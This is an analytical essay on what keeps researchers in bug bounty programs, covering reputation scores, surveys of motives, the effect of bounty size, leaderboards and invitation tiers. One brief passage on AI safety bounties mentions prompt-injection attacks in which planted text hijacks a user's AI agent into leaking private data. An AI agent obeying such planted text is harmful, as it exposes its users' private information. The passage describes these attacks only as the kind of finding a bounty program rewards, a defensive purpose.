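# What keeps researchers in bounty programs besides money: leaderboards, feedback, purpose, events and jobs

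## How bounty programs work, and the claim that money is not enough

A bounty program is a standing offer by an organization to reward outsiders who find flaws in its systems and report them under published rules. These outsiders, called hunters, range from students to security professionals with day jobs. Netscape ran the first known program in 1995 (Ruohonen and Allodi, *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, 2018), but the practice became common only in the early 2010s, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others opened programs. Most bounty work now runs through platforms, which are companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd that host many organizations' programs and connect them with hunters. According to HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, hunters on its platform earn a total of $81 million a year, and the average bounty is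 $1,090.

Hunters draw no wage and can stop whenever they like, so an organization that wants steady testing has to give them reasons to return. Money is the obvious one. Security teams care whether it is enough and what else helps, and lately so do AI developers, some of whom offer bounties for reports of harmful behavior by their models.

### One report, from the rules to the payment

The organization running a bounty program first sets the scope (which systems hunters may test, and for what kinds of flaw), the limits on how they may test, and a scale of rewards by severity. It often adds a safe harbor, a commitment not to take legal action against hunters who follow the rules. Hunters then look for flaws on their own time. If they find one, they write a report explaining what it is, how to reproduce it, and what an attacker could do with it.

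The report then goes through triage, the first check of whether it is valid, new, in scope and serious. The software company GitLab publishes its procedure in a handbook page, *HackerOne Process*. Triage staff at HackerOne look at the report first. GitLab's own engineers then review that validation, investigate further if needed, and decide whether the report is out of scope, belongs with ordinary feature work, or duplicates an earlier report of the same flaw. If none of these applies, they score its severity, copy it into the company's issue tracker with a due date, and mark it "triaged".

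Someone still has to fix the flaw, and a report can wait months at this stage. For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 bounty program managers. The managers described searching their own companies for the engineer responsible, who might deny that the flaw was serious or insist that a colleague should fix it. One had to battle with developers to get them to accept a 90-day limit. After the fix, the hunter may retest the system, and the program closes the report as resolved.

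Hunters usually get paid after the developers confirm the flaw, but they may not learn the amount right away. On Cantina, another platform, a client can confirm a finding and disclose the payout some days later, according to the help page *What do finding statuses mean on bug bounties?*

Many reports never get that far. On HackerOne a failed report can even leave the hunter worse off, because most outcomes move the hunter's reputation score, a running total that rises with valid reports and falls with invalid ones. The outcomes, with their effects, come from HackerOne's *Report States*:

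| Outcome | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The organization has dealt with the flaw | +7 |
| Informative | The report is accurate but calls for no action, often because it is out of scope or describes a risk the organization accepts | 0 |
| Duplicate | The organization already knew of the flaw | +2, 0 or −5, depending on how the original report closes |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible flaw | −5 |
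| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is incomprehensible or abusive | −10 |

Duplicates are the hardest of these to guard against. A careful hunter can read the scope and check that an attack works, but usually cannot see what others have already submitted. Slow repairs also give more people time to find the same flaw. Cantina pays nothing for duplicates, but one manager who spoke to Plantin and Hurel adds a bonus for a detailed report even when it is a duplicate. Others pay for out-of-scope flaws that interest their security team.

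Much of the work hunters submit goes unpaid. GitHub (2018) reviewed 840 submissions to its program in 2017 and rewarded 121, about 14%. The year before, it resolved 48 of 795. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reviews the book chapter *Fixing a Hole* by Ryan Ellis and colleagues and repeats its lower figure of 4–5% for the share of bugs sent to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub that qualified for payment. These numbers are old, and they probably understate a skilled hunter's chances because many submissions are raw output from automated scanners. A beginner's chances may be even lower than these figures.

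### What a platform adds

An organization can run a bounty program alone or have a platform handle the logistics. The platform advises on scope and rewards, runs background checks, pays people across currencies and tax systems, and, for an extra fee, does the first round of triage. It also finds hunters for private programs, which are open only by invitation. In 2018, Ruohonen and Allodi put HackerOne's commission at 20% of the rewards. They describe such a platform as a two-sided market, in which more hunters attract more client organizations and vice versa, so the platform has to build and keep a critical mass of both.

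Clients still do much of the work of attracting and keeping hunters. The managers in Plantin and Hurel recruit through Signal groups and Slack channels, visit universities, and train people on products too complicated to test without preparation. One manager wanted hunters to be loyal to the company rather than the platform, because a company may change platforms. The platform may not share the company's interest in keeping a hunter, since someone who leaves one HackerOne program for another is still working through HackerOne.

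### Joining and staying

Retention is whether hunters keep taking part after they join. A program can be good at attracting hunters and bad at retaining them, or the reverse. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), a study of what hunters weigh when they choose programs, notes that programs compete for productive hunters and that older programs struggle to keep up their pool of hunters.

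The clearest figures on this come from an analysis of more than 2,500 active hunters that HackerOne published in about 2016. The average program had 16 participating hunters a month, 6 of them repeat participants, while the top programs had 56, including 19 repeats. Repeat hunters accounted for most of the resolved reports and an even larger share of the bounties. The average payout also rose with each further valid report a hunter made to the same program. HackerOne concluded that loyalty benefits both hunters and programs. This may be right, since people do learn a system by working on it, but the pattern would look much the same if hunters never improved and the weaker ones gave up after a report or two. The data therefore show that hunters who stay are valuable, but they are weaker evidence of how much a program gains by persuading someone to stay who would otherwise have left.

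Staying also means different things to different hunters. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) separates contributors who focus on particular programs from those who work across many. The first group tended to see themselves as security researchers or developers rather than bounty hunters. The most productive hunters normally move between programs. In the data that Trail of Bits reviewed, the top 1% had submitted bugs to an average of nearly five programs each. This movement gives an organizer who wants one system tested in depth much more reason to worry than one who wants a healthy supply of testers in general.

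### What an AI safety bounty is

An AI safety bounty rewards people for showing harmful or unintended behavior by an AI system, such as getting a model to do something dangerous that it should refuse to do. Flaws in the surrounding software, such as one that lets someone break into the developer's servers, are covered by ordinary security bounties.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public program of this kind in March 2026, alongside its existing security bounty, and may pass reports from one to the other. It accepts, for example, attacks in which an outsider plants text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold reflects the fact that, in this field, a model may behave differently on each attempt. As in other bounty programs, hunters risk doing unpaid work. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its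 content rules, are out of scope, and a hunter who only gets the model to use rude language earns nothing.

### Levermore's claim and his figures

Patrick Levermore made the case for such bounties in 2023, in Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a report for the think tank of that name. He advised organizers to offer more than cash, and named five things that he credits with keeping people regularly engaged:

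- leaderboards
- feedback and interaction
- an explanation of the concerns behind the work and the ethical reasons for doing it
- community events
- job opportunities

Occasional one-off prizes, he added, will not by themselves maintain the kind of engagement that security bounties have.

In support, Levermore cites HackerOne surveys in which learning outranked money as a motive, and says that fewer than 1% of the accounts registered on HackerOne have ever earned a cash prize. He gives no source for the 1% and cites no study for any of the five items. Elsewhere in the report, he divides HackerOne's 2021 payouts of $57 million by its one million registered users and gets $57 per user. From this and similar ratios for earlier years, he infers that security bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money.

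The $57 million is an estimate. According to a note in the report, HackerOne had announced cumulative payouts of $100 million in 2020 and $230 million in 2022, and Levermore divided the $130 million difference between 2021 and 2022 by assuming steady growth. The figure for 2021 may be slightly too high, because the total had probably gone well past $100 million by December 2020. HackerOne had paid out more than $80 million by February 2020, according to its *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), and hunters earned $40 million that year. The ratios also don't form a trend, although they appear to fall from $142 in 2018 to $57 in 2021. The $142 is all the bounties HackerOne had paid by the end of 2017, which HackerOne's *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018) puts at $23.5 million, divided by the 166,000 users then registered, whereas the later ratios use a single year's payouts.

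The larger difficulty is that the number of accounts is cumulative, so someone who signed up in 2015 and never came back still counts in 2021. HackerOne (2019) reported more than 600 new registrations a day. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) calls its million users a community of "potential hackers", many of them still exploring and learning. Trail of Bits describes zombie accounts and people who never find a bug. The 2016 analysis of active hunters covered about 2,500 people, at a time when registrations were probably already in the tens of thousands or more.

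The 1% figure therefore fits two explanations equally well. The other 99% of hunters may carry on without pay because they have other reasons, or they may have registered, looked around, perhaps had one report rejected, and left. The second would be a sign of poor retention. To decide between them, we would need to know how many unpaid hunters were still submitting reports a year after their first, and neither the 1% nor the $57 figure includes that information.

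The general idea that researchers are motivated by more than money has better support. Ruohonen and Allodi found that Open Bug Bounty, a platform that does not itself pay for reports, took in nearly 160,000 web vulnerabilities between 2015 and late 2017. A relatively small number of participants supplied most of them. The flaws were mostly simple, some participants used automated tools, and Ruohonen and Allodi suspect that the lack of pay pushed people toward quantity over quality. So people will do a good deal of this work for no guaranteed reward, though perhaps not the work that is most useful to a program.

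Top hunters' earnings give some support to the claim that money is not enough. Trail of Bits calculated that the seven most productive hunters in a Facebook data set averaged $34,255 a year, and the top six in a HackerOne data set $16,544. People that skilled could surely earn more in a salaried job. The reviewer guessed that they already do, and that they hunt on the side with scanners set to alert them when a suitable program opens. If that takes them only a few hours a week, the money may be quite good for the time, and their participation needs no other explanation. Trail of Bits sells the kind of code audit that it recommends in place of bounties, so it has some interest in making bounties look unrewarding.

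### What would have to be true of each of the five

An item on Levermore's list aids retention only if hunters who get it keep reporting for longer than similar hunters who don't, at the same pay. This is hard to show, because programs tend to give extras to the people most likely to stay anyway. One of the managers in Plantin and Hurel invites hunters from the public program into the private one once they are active and sending valuable reports. These hunters may well stay loyal afterwards, but that wouldn't show that the invitation worked, because they were loyal before it. The invitation also typically brings better rewards, so any effect it did have would be partly due to money.

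A leaderboard publicly ranks hunters by points over a stated period. It has to matter to hunters far from the top, because a few people produce so much of the output that most hunters will never rank high. If the ranking motivates ten leaders but discourages several hundred beginners, overall retention could fall. A leaderboard would also do little good if the easiest way to climb it were to submit many trivial reports.

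The effect of feedback is best studied among hunters whose reports were duplicates or invalid, because a hunter whose first report earned $1,000 has a reason to send a second, however curt the reply. If feedback matters, those who get a prompt answer with reasons should come back more often than those who wait weeks for a bare closure notice. Any comparison has to allow for clear, serious reports being easier to answer quickly.

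Explaining why the work matters can add something only for hunters who did not already know or believe it. The effect then has to last through months of dull searching. Such an appeal could plausibly bring in new people and do nothing to keep them.

Events raise activity while they last, almost by definition. They improve retention only if attendees submit more in the following months than they would have if they had stayed home, which is hard to establish when organizers invite only proven hunters.

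A hunter who gets a job may stop hunting, so the prospect of employment has to keep enough others hunting to make up for those who leave. Hunters also need some reason to believe that employers hire people on the strength of their bounty reports. When a company hires its best hunter for its own security team, its bounty program loses a hunter, though the hire may suit everyone involved.

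## What hunters say they want, and what their behavior shows

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Omer Akgul and colleagues used two surveys and a round of interviews to ask hunters in unusual detail what keeps them in bounty programs. Money came first, but only slightly ahead of learning, and most of what Levermore recommends came lower. Data on hunters' behavior are harder to interpret. They suggest that hunters tend to move to newer programs, but they don't make clear how much difference a higher bounty makes.

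### How hunters ranked the benefits

In 2019, Akgul and colleagues asked 56 hunters, recruited through social media, mailing lists and Slack channels, to list everything that mattered to them about bounty work. After merging overlapping answers, they had 54 factors in four groups: reasons for choosing a program, benefits of hunting, challenges, and useful features of platforms.

In a second survey, 159 hunters rated each factor on a seven-point scale, which for benefits ran from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Most of them probably responded to a direct message the team had sent to 586 hunters with a recent public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The team also interviewed 24 hunters about the reasons for their answers, in sessions that averaged 43 minutes.

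The obvious way to analyze such ratings is to average them. Akgul and colleagues preferred not to, because an average assumes that the step from "moderately" to "very" important is the same size as the step from "very" to "extremely". They used only the order in which each hunter placed two factors. A hunter who rates money above reputation gives money a win over reputation, much as if the two had played a match. The Bradley–Terry model then finds the set of scores, called worths, that best fits all the wins and losses, on the assumption that

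P(a hunter ranks A above B) = worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)

For each of the ten benefits, the table shows the worth, the average rating, and the number of hunters in the first survey who listed it without prompting. The worths add up to about 1.

| Benefit | Worth | Average rating (out of 7) | Listed it unprompted (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | 6.31 | 42 |
| Learning | 0.170 | 6.18 | 32 |
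| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 6.08 | 20 |
| Legal safe harbor | 0.118 | 5.96 | 4 |
| Flexible hours and place | 0.095 | 5.85 | 16 |
| Career | 0.091 | 5.71 | 11 |
| Community | 0.071 | 5.52 | 3 |
| Altruism | 0.062 | 5.54 | 5 |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 5.36 | 14 |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 | 4.35 | 4 |

On these figures, a hunter ranks money above reputation with probability 0.191 ÷ (0.191 + 0.048), or about 80%, and above learning with probability 53%. Scores can be compared only within a group, so the 0.191 for money can't be compared with the 0.130 for slow replies, which were scored among the challenges. The scores also don't show how much pay a hunter would trade for something else. A hunter who ranks money slightly above learning might give up a lot of pay for a program that teaches a new skill, or none at all.

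The worths also exaggerate the differences between motivators. Hunters rated almost all of them as important, and even reputation averaged between "moderately" and "very" important. Akgul and colleagues call reputation one of the least important motivators, which is true relative to the others, but a quarter of the first group had named it unprompted, more than named career, community or altruism. By contrast, few hunters listed safe harbor unprompted, but many rated it highly once asked. The team suggests this may be because people mainly notice safe harbor when it is missing.

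Four of Levermore's five items have rough counterparts in the table: career for job opportunities, community for events, altruism for explaining why the work matters, and reputation for leaderboards. They rank sixth to ninth out of ten. According to the model, the probability that a hunter would rank learning above each of them ranges from 65% for career to 78% for reputation. The fifth item, feedback, has no counterpart in the table, but hunters rated slow or missing replies the worst of 16 challenges.

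The survey's categories match Levermore's list only loosely. In the survey, "community" meant that bounty work creates a community of hunters, not that a company had invited them to an event. "Altruism" meant wanting to make the internet safer, which a hunter may want without any explanation from the organizer. Still, judged only by what hunters say is important, Levermore's list would look odd. It leaves out enjoyment, safe harbor and flexibility, and covers learning only where hunters learn from feedback or each other.

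Money ranks first, but eight of the 24 hunters interviewed said something else mattered more to them. Seven said a program's published rewards were a poor guide to what they would earn there, since their earnings also depend on how many bugs they expect to find. One preferred a program with modest payouts because he knew it well and so submitted more. In a sense he stays for the money, but a competitor could not easily lure him away with a slightly higher bounty.

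### Why platform surveys sometimes put learning first

In the survey behind HackerOne's 2021 report, 85% of hunters said they hacked to learn, 76% to make money, 65% for fun, 62% for their careers and 47% to protect others. These figures add up to 335%, so respondents could evidently choose several answers. The percentages therefore show how many hunters have each motive, not how much it matters to them. Someone who hunts mainly for money but also likes picking up new techniques counts equally toward both, so most hunters could still care more about money than learning.

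Learning has also not stayed ahead of money. In HackerOne's 2024 survey, 77% of hunters cited income and 64% cited learning. The share citing money had hardly changed since 2021, while the share citing learning had fallen by 21 points. Hunters' motives may have changed, or different hunters may have answered. The wording may have changed too, since the 2024 summary refers to improving one's "income potential" and not just to making money. Levermore cites surveys in which learning outranks money, but that ranking depends on the survey year.

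Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026) is a newer survey with different questions and over 2,000 responses from hunters on its platform. According to Digital IT News' *Inside the Mind of a Hacker*, 75% said hacking is becoming more about money than curiosity. Yet Bugcrowd also found that 85% believe reporting a critical vulnerability is more important than making money from it, close to the 87% in *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2023* (2023).

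These answers are compatible, since one is an opinion about where hacking in general is heading and the other is a moral principle that is easy to endorse. A hunter can sincerely hold the principle and still spend every evening on the programs that pay best. Help Net Security's *What motivates hackers and what makes them walk away* describes the same community as staying involved for a mix of money, learning and professional growth, and we probably can't learn much more than that from questions like these.

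Platforms survey many more hunters than Akgul and colleagues did. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) draws on more than 1,820, compared with 159 in the academic study. But platforms survey their own users and decide which results to publish. The academic sample is also limited. Even if all 159 respondents came from the 586 direct messages, only 27% of the people contacted replied. Most respondents were young (124 were under 30), and of the 115 who gave their bounty income, 90 made less than $30,000 a year from it. The ranking therefore comes mostly from part-timers, and full-time hunters might order things differently.

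Akgul and colleagues regard the platform reports as marketing, with some reason. Platforms sell organizations access to hunters, and clients are no doubt pleased to hear that those hunters are curious and well-meaning. Part of the motivation chapter in HackerOne's *The 2019 Hacker Report* (2019) is titled "Curiosity Means More Than Money". But a platform that takes a commission on rewards also has a commercial reason to stress money, because it earns more when clients pay more.

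### What a higher bounty buys

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated that higher bounties bring in only a few more valid reports. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, and Ng worked in the company's data science department. For the median program, they estimated that raising the bounty by 1% increases valid reports by between 0.1% and 0.2% (a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). They concluded from this that motives other than money largely drive hunters.

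Sridhar and Ng modeled the number of valid reports a program receives in a month as depending on the logarithm of its average bounty, along with its age, how fast it resolves reports, the company's revenue and a few other factors. The coefficient on the logarithm of the bounty was between 0.68 and 0.79 in their main versions of the model. Doubling the bounty therefore adds about half a report a month (the coefficient times 0.69, the logarithm of 2). That is a gain of 12–14% for the median program, which received four reports a month. Dividing the coefficient by four gives an elasticity of 0.17 to 0.20.

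Because the model adds the same half a report to every program, the elasticity depends on how many reports a program gets. It would be above 0.6 for a program with one report a month and below 0.05 for one with twenty. A figure like this isn't enough to conclude that hunters are insensitive to price.

Sridhar and Ng may also have underestimated the effect of bounties. To separate cause from effect, they used instrumental variables, which shift a suspected cause and affect the outcome only through that cause. They used news of data breaches as the instrument for the launch of new programs, and a program's resolution times three months earlier as the instrument for its current resolution times. They had no instrument for the bounty itself. If programs raise their bounties when reports dry up, high bounties will coincide with few reports, and money will seem to matter less than it does.

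The severity of the bugs creates a similar bias. A single critical flaw in a quiet month raises the average bounty, and a batch of trivial ones lowers it. Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity and say they probably underestimate the elasticity as a result. They also had no measure of scope, which could bias the estimate upward, since companies with large systems may both pay well and have more flaws to find.

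Even if the estimate were exactly right, it wouldn't show that hunters care little about money, because the number of reports also depends on how many flaws there are to find. If a program has only five flaws that anyone can find in a month, doubling the bounty may get them found sooner, or by better people, but it can't produce ten reports. Every program in the data also paid cash, so the estimate can't be used to predict what would happen if one stopped. Some HackerOne program managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers are the least sensitive to bounty size and that the best hunters are more sensitive. If they are right, a program could lower its bounties, see little change in the number of reports, and lose the people it most wanted to keep.

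More recent figures from HackerOne suggest a stronger response. The company looked at 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%, and compared the number of valid reports in the 12 weeks before and after each cut. Reports fell by 22% on average, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 22% fall would require a cut of about 70%. Some of the cuts may have been that deep. Hunters may also resent a cut more than they mind a bounty that was low from the start.

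Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because reports tail off as a program ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate of this decline in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). At that rate, a program that cut its bounties six months after launch would have lost about 17% of its reports over the same interval without the cut, and a two-year-old program would have lost less than 5%. Aging could therefore account for most of the drop at young programs but not at established ones. On balance, the HackerOne comparison is moderate evidence that pay matters for keeping reports coming, though HackerOne has an interest in clients not cutting bounties.

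### Moving on to newer programs

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programs on HackerOne up to February 2016. Most programs had a burst of discoveries in the weeks after launch, then a long decline. During the decline, the number of discoveries per week was roughly proportional to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By week 16 a typical program was receiving about a third as many discoveries as in week 1.

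They then asked whether it pays a hunter to persist with one program. They calculated the expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a given number of bugs by the total reward for reaching it. Within a single program, going from one bug to ten raises the reward about 25-fold but cuts the chance about 70-fold, so the expected payoff falls to roughly a third. When they counted a hunter's bugs across all programs, the reward grew 17-fold while the chance shrank only 11-fold, so the expected payoff rose by about half. A hunter who thinks only about money therefore has a reason to keep hunting across programs rather than stay with one.

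New programs seem to draw hunters away from existing ones. In the simpler versions of Maillart and colleagues' model, each program launched in a given month was associated with 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports that month at each existing program. When they let the effect vary with the existing program's age, young programs lost the most reports, and the loss disappeared for programs older than about 16 to 22 months.

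Sridhar and Ng, whose data also covered private programs, found no statistically significant effect of new launches. They objected that the earlier analysis could have reversed cause and effect, because companies may join a platform when they see existing programs receiving many reports. But that would make launches coincide with high numbers of reports, which would tend to hide a loss rather than create the appearance of one. Their own estimate is also imprecise enough that each launch could reduce an existing program's reports by nearly half a report a month, a considerable drop for a program that gets four.

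An earlier Stanford version of their work, also called *Hacking for Good*, reports the same elasticity but concludes that new programs do take reports from existing ones. It also did not confirm the published article's conclusion that programs receive fewer reports as they age. Because these two findings differ between versions, it seems unwise to rely heavily on either.

More important for retention, the regression on new launches counts reports per program and does not follow individual hunters. A fall in reports may mean that regulars left, or that newcomers who would have joined went elsewhere. The payoff calculation does count each hunter's bugs, but it treats a decision to stop as equivalent to having no chance of finding another. It therefore can't distinguish someone who leaves because the program ignored three emails from someone who has run out of ideas. Bad treatment could explain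 part of the rapid decline within a program, but the data can't show how much.

Contrary to most advice on retention, Maillart and colleagues recommended that programs put resources into recruiting new hunters rather than keeping those who have already done well, because new hunters bring different skills. In their data, a program with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many bugs reported. But large systems attract more hunters and contain more bugs, so a program can't use this pattern to predict what it would gain by recruiting.

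The advice also fits some programs better than others. A hunter may well find every bug they can in software that rarely changes. But when developers add code every week, someone who already knows the system has an advantage, as the interviewee with the modest payouts discovered.

Hunters' behavior here differs from what they say. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, the age of a program ranked 13th out of 15 reasons for choosing it. Yet half of the interviewees preferred newer programs, while six preferred older ones, and many used age as a clue to how many bugs remained. Because hunters don't care about age itself, asking them about it directly in a survey will miss its influence. The same could be true of anything else they value for what it leads to.

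### Why a valued benefit may keep nobody

All these surveys largely miss the hunters who quit, who could say the most about retention. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they also could not reach people who wanted to hunt but never managed to. Missing those who quit can severely distort findings about retention. Suppose 100 people join a program, 40 of them mainly for recognition, and 30 of those 40 leave because they can't climb the rankings. A survey of the remaining 70 would find that recognition is the main motive of only 14%, so it would seem unimportant even though the lack of it caused every departure.

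In the first survey, the team asked hunters what made them stop working on a program. The answers overlapped so much with general complaints that the team merged the two to keep the second survey short. The ratings therefore show which problems hunters find hard, but not which ones make them leave. For instance, duplicates rank fifth among the challenges, but four interviewees considered them inevitable.

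Hunters can also value a benefit that doesn't affect which programs they choose. Nearly all bounty work is flexible, so flexibility may explain why someone hunts instead of taking a second job, but not why they return to one program and abandon another. Safe harbor is already almost as standard on some platforms. One interviewee didn't check for it because he expected every program on HackerOne to have it. Including it wouldn't set a program apart there, although the organizer might lose hunters by leaving it out.

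Benefits that hunters rank low may matter more than their scores suggest. Some hunters keep their reputation up to get invitations to private programs, and would presumably rate the invitations above the reputation. An organizer needs to know how much adding a benefit would change hunters' behavior, which depends on what they already have. A hunter who rates money at seven and community at five may earn enough from a day job and know no other hunters. An evening with other hunters could do more to bring that person back than another $100 on the bounty.

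## Leaderboards and reputation scores

People who recommend leaderboards may mean different things. Some may want recognition, such as a hall of fame that lists everyone who has sent a valid report without ranking them. Others may want competition through a public ranking, where a hunter can rise only by passing someone else. Platforms can also use the scores behind a ranking to decide who gets into private programs or whose reports a program will accept.

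Status and money are hard to separate as motives because platforms tend to combine them. On HackerOne, the points that raise a hunter's public ranking also improve the hunter's chances of being invited to better-paid work. Someone who checks the ranking every morning may care about status, or may just want those invitations.

### Why hunters value invitations more than scores

In the survey for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, hunters rated the usefulness of 13 platform features. Private program invitations came fourth, with a worth of 0.107, and the reputation system came twelfth, with 0.043. On these figures, a hunter would rank invitations above the reputation system about 71% of the time. The gap is puzzling at first, because hunters get invitations largely by having good scores.

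HackerOne presents its ranking mainly as a way to get private invitations. Its help page *90-Day Leaderboard* answers the question "Why should I care about my ranking?" by saying that a higher rank brings a better chance of being invited. In the page's example of four hunters, the leader has a 40% chance of receiving each invitation, and the others have 30%, 20% and 10%. If the same pattern held across all 100 places on the board, the leader would have about a 2% chance, the hunter in 50th place 1%, and the hunter in last place 0.02%.

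A better explanation is probably that a scoring system determines who gets invitations without increasing their number, so hunters as a group gain little from being scored even though each has a reason to want a higher score. Wanting a score only for the invitations can't be the whole explanation, because a hunter who thought the reputation system produced them might call it as useful as the invitations.

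The low rating is therefore weak evidence that scores don't affect behavior. A hunter may not care about recognition but still avoid sending a doubtful report because it could lose them points. The rating is better evidence against the idea that most hunters enjoy the competition, although three of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed were content with only a reputation boost instead of money. Invitations also have limited appeal. When hunters rated their reasons for choosing a program, whether it was private or public ranked eighth out of 15.

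### Reputation, signal and impact

A new hunter on HackerOne starts with a reputation of 100, and the score can never fall below zero. Each report's outcome adds or subtracts points, from +7 for a valid report to −10 for spam. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a bounty adds further points, depending on how it compares with the program's other bounties. The comparison uses the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the bounties spread around their average. The last column below applies the rule to an imaginary program with an average bounty of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $800.

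| Size of the bounty | Points | In the imaginary program |
|---|---|---|
| At least one standard deviation above average | +50 | $1,800 or more |
| Above average by less than that | +25 | Between $1,000 and $1,800 |
| Average, or below it by up to one standard deviation | +15 | $200 to $1,000 |
| Further below average | +10 | Under $200 |

Points depend on how a bounty compares with the program's average, so a $500 bounty can earn 50 points at a program that pays little and 10 at one that pays a lot. A hunter therefore doesn't need to work for the richest companies to build a reputation. A program's first ten bounties initially earn 10 points each, and HackerOne recalculates those points once there are enough bounties to calculate an average.

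Reputation adds up over a career, so it favors people who have sent a lot of reports. HackerOne conceded in *Expanding Reputation* that the total "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", and introduced two averages to correct this. *Signal & Impact* defines signal as a hunter's average points from report outcomes, on a scale from −10 to 7, and impact as the average points per bounty, from 0 to 50. HackerOne calculates signal only for hunters with more than three closed reports, and impact only for those with more than three bounties.

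Signal leaves out duplicates, informative reports and reports that hunters close themselves. For a hunter whose remaining reports are all either resolved or not applicable, the arithmetic is simple. If *v* is the share that are resolved, then

signal = 7*v* − 5(1 − *v*) = 12*v* − 5

A signal of 0 therefore means about 42% of the counted reports were valid, a signal of 1 means half were, and a signal of 3 means two-thirds were.

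A program can set a minimum signal and limit how many reports it takes from hunters below it. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes 0 as the long-standing default for most programs, suggests 1 for teams that want fewer reports, and warns that only a minority of active hunters exceed 3. HackerOne counts only the last 365 days for this purpose, so hunters have to maintain their record and can recover from a bad start.

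### Two hunters compared

Suppose two hunters, Ines and Tom, spend 90 days on the imaginary program. Ines files 40 reports. Of these, 24 describe valid minor flaws that earn $300 each, and the other 16 are not applicable. Tom files five reports of critical flaws and earns $3,000 for each.

Ines gets 24 × 7 = 168 points for her valid reports and 24 × 15 = 360 for their bounties, and loses 16 × 5 = 80 for her invalid reports. Tom gets 5 × 7 = 35 points for his valid reports and 5 × 50 = 250 for their bounties.

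| Measure | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation gained | 448 | 285 |
| Signal | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Impact | 15 | 50 |
| Reputation from high and critical flaws only | 0 | 285 |
| Money earned | $7,200 | $15,000 |

Ines leads on reputation, and Tom leads on every other measure. The penalty for invalid reports hardly slows her gains in reputation. A valid minor report earns her 22 points and an invalid one takes away 5, so a guess is worth sending for reputation if it has more than a 5 in 27 chance (about 19%) of being right. To keep her signal at zero or above, she needs to be right 42% of the time. The program has to read all 16 invalid reports.

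Tom would probably also lead the 90-day leaderboard, which multiplies reputation by the hunter's percentiles for signal and impact. If Tom were at the 95th percentile on both, Ines would need to be at about the 76th on both to match him. Her impact of 15 makes that unlikely, since even the smallest bounty earns 10. Under this formula, a hunter in Ines's position would do better to look for one serious flaw than to keep guessing.

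### How companies rank hunters

Google and Microsoft now both rank hunters by money. Google's *0x0A Leaderboard* orders them by total reward. Microsoft still used points for its annual list of Most Valuable Researchers for July 2024 to June 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), but announced in *From points to payouts* (2026) that bounty awards would replace points from July 2026.

Microsoft had used points because it paid bounties only for selected products and wanted to credit valuable reports about the rest. In December 2025 it extended bounties to many more products, so it had less need for points. It now publishes the annual ranking in July and another in January, along with lists of the top ten hunters in some programs. A high place can lead to an invitation to an event such as Microsoft's Zero Day Quest.

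Ranking by money is easy to understand, and it stops hunters from chasing points on work that Microsoft values less. But the leaderboard then rewards the same work that the bounties already reward. If Microsoft's hunters become more active under the new system, it will be hard to tell whether they are responding to the ranking or the pay.

Alongside its new ranking, Microsoft promised a separate honorable mentions list of everyone who sends a valid report during the year. Microsoft says its current Special Mentions cover valid reports of security vulnerabilities or AI safety problems, even if they earned neither a bounty nor a rank. One low-severity report is enough if the hunter agrees to be listed, so a beginner can realistically hope to appear there, though not in the top ten.

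In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, launched a loyalty program called Hacker Plus, which placed hunters in five leagues, from bronze to diamond, and paid those in higher leagues a larger bonus on top of each bounty. Tiers are less harsh than a ranking because one hunter's promotion need not push another down. As with Microsoft's ranking, though, a hunter who works harder to reach the next league may want either the title or the bonus.

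### GitHub's invitation-only tier

The code-hosting company GitHub made access a much larger part of its program in July 2026. As GitHub (2026) announced, a permanent VIP program now offers invited hunters higher payouts, faster replies and closer work with its engineers. To qualify, a hunter needs enough valid findings at any one level of severity:

| Severity | Findings needed for VIP | Public payout | VIP payout |
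|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | 4 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | 2 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | 1 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub sums up the change by saying that hunters "earn more by submitting better". The payouts reward better submissions, but the entry requirements do so less consistently. At the new public rates, a hunter who qualifies with one critical flaw or two high-severity ones will have earned $10,000, while one who qualifies with seven low-severity flaws will have earned $1,750. A patient hunter can therefore qualify by finding small flaws and then earn four times as much for each further one.

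The new tier is easier to reach than the earlier VIP tier and has a much more obvious reward. Under the earlier rules, GitHub (2023) required at least $20,000 in lifetime earnings from its program and two reports in the previous two years. The advertised benefits were early access to unreleased features, contact with staff, and exclusive merchandise.

Published thresholds have an advantage over rankings in retaining hunters because reaching them doesn't depend on what anyone else does. A hunter with three medium findings knows that one more will be enough, while a hunter ranked 140th can work for a month and finish 150th. Hunters close to qualifying have a reason to return, and the higher payouts encourage those who have qualified to stay. The payouts also make GitHub's regulars more expensive for another company to lure away. But this system retains hunters mostly through pay, using a score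 to determine who qualifies.

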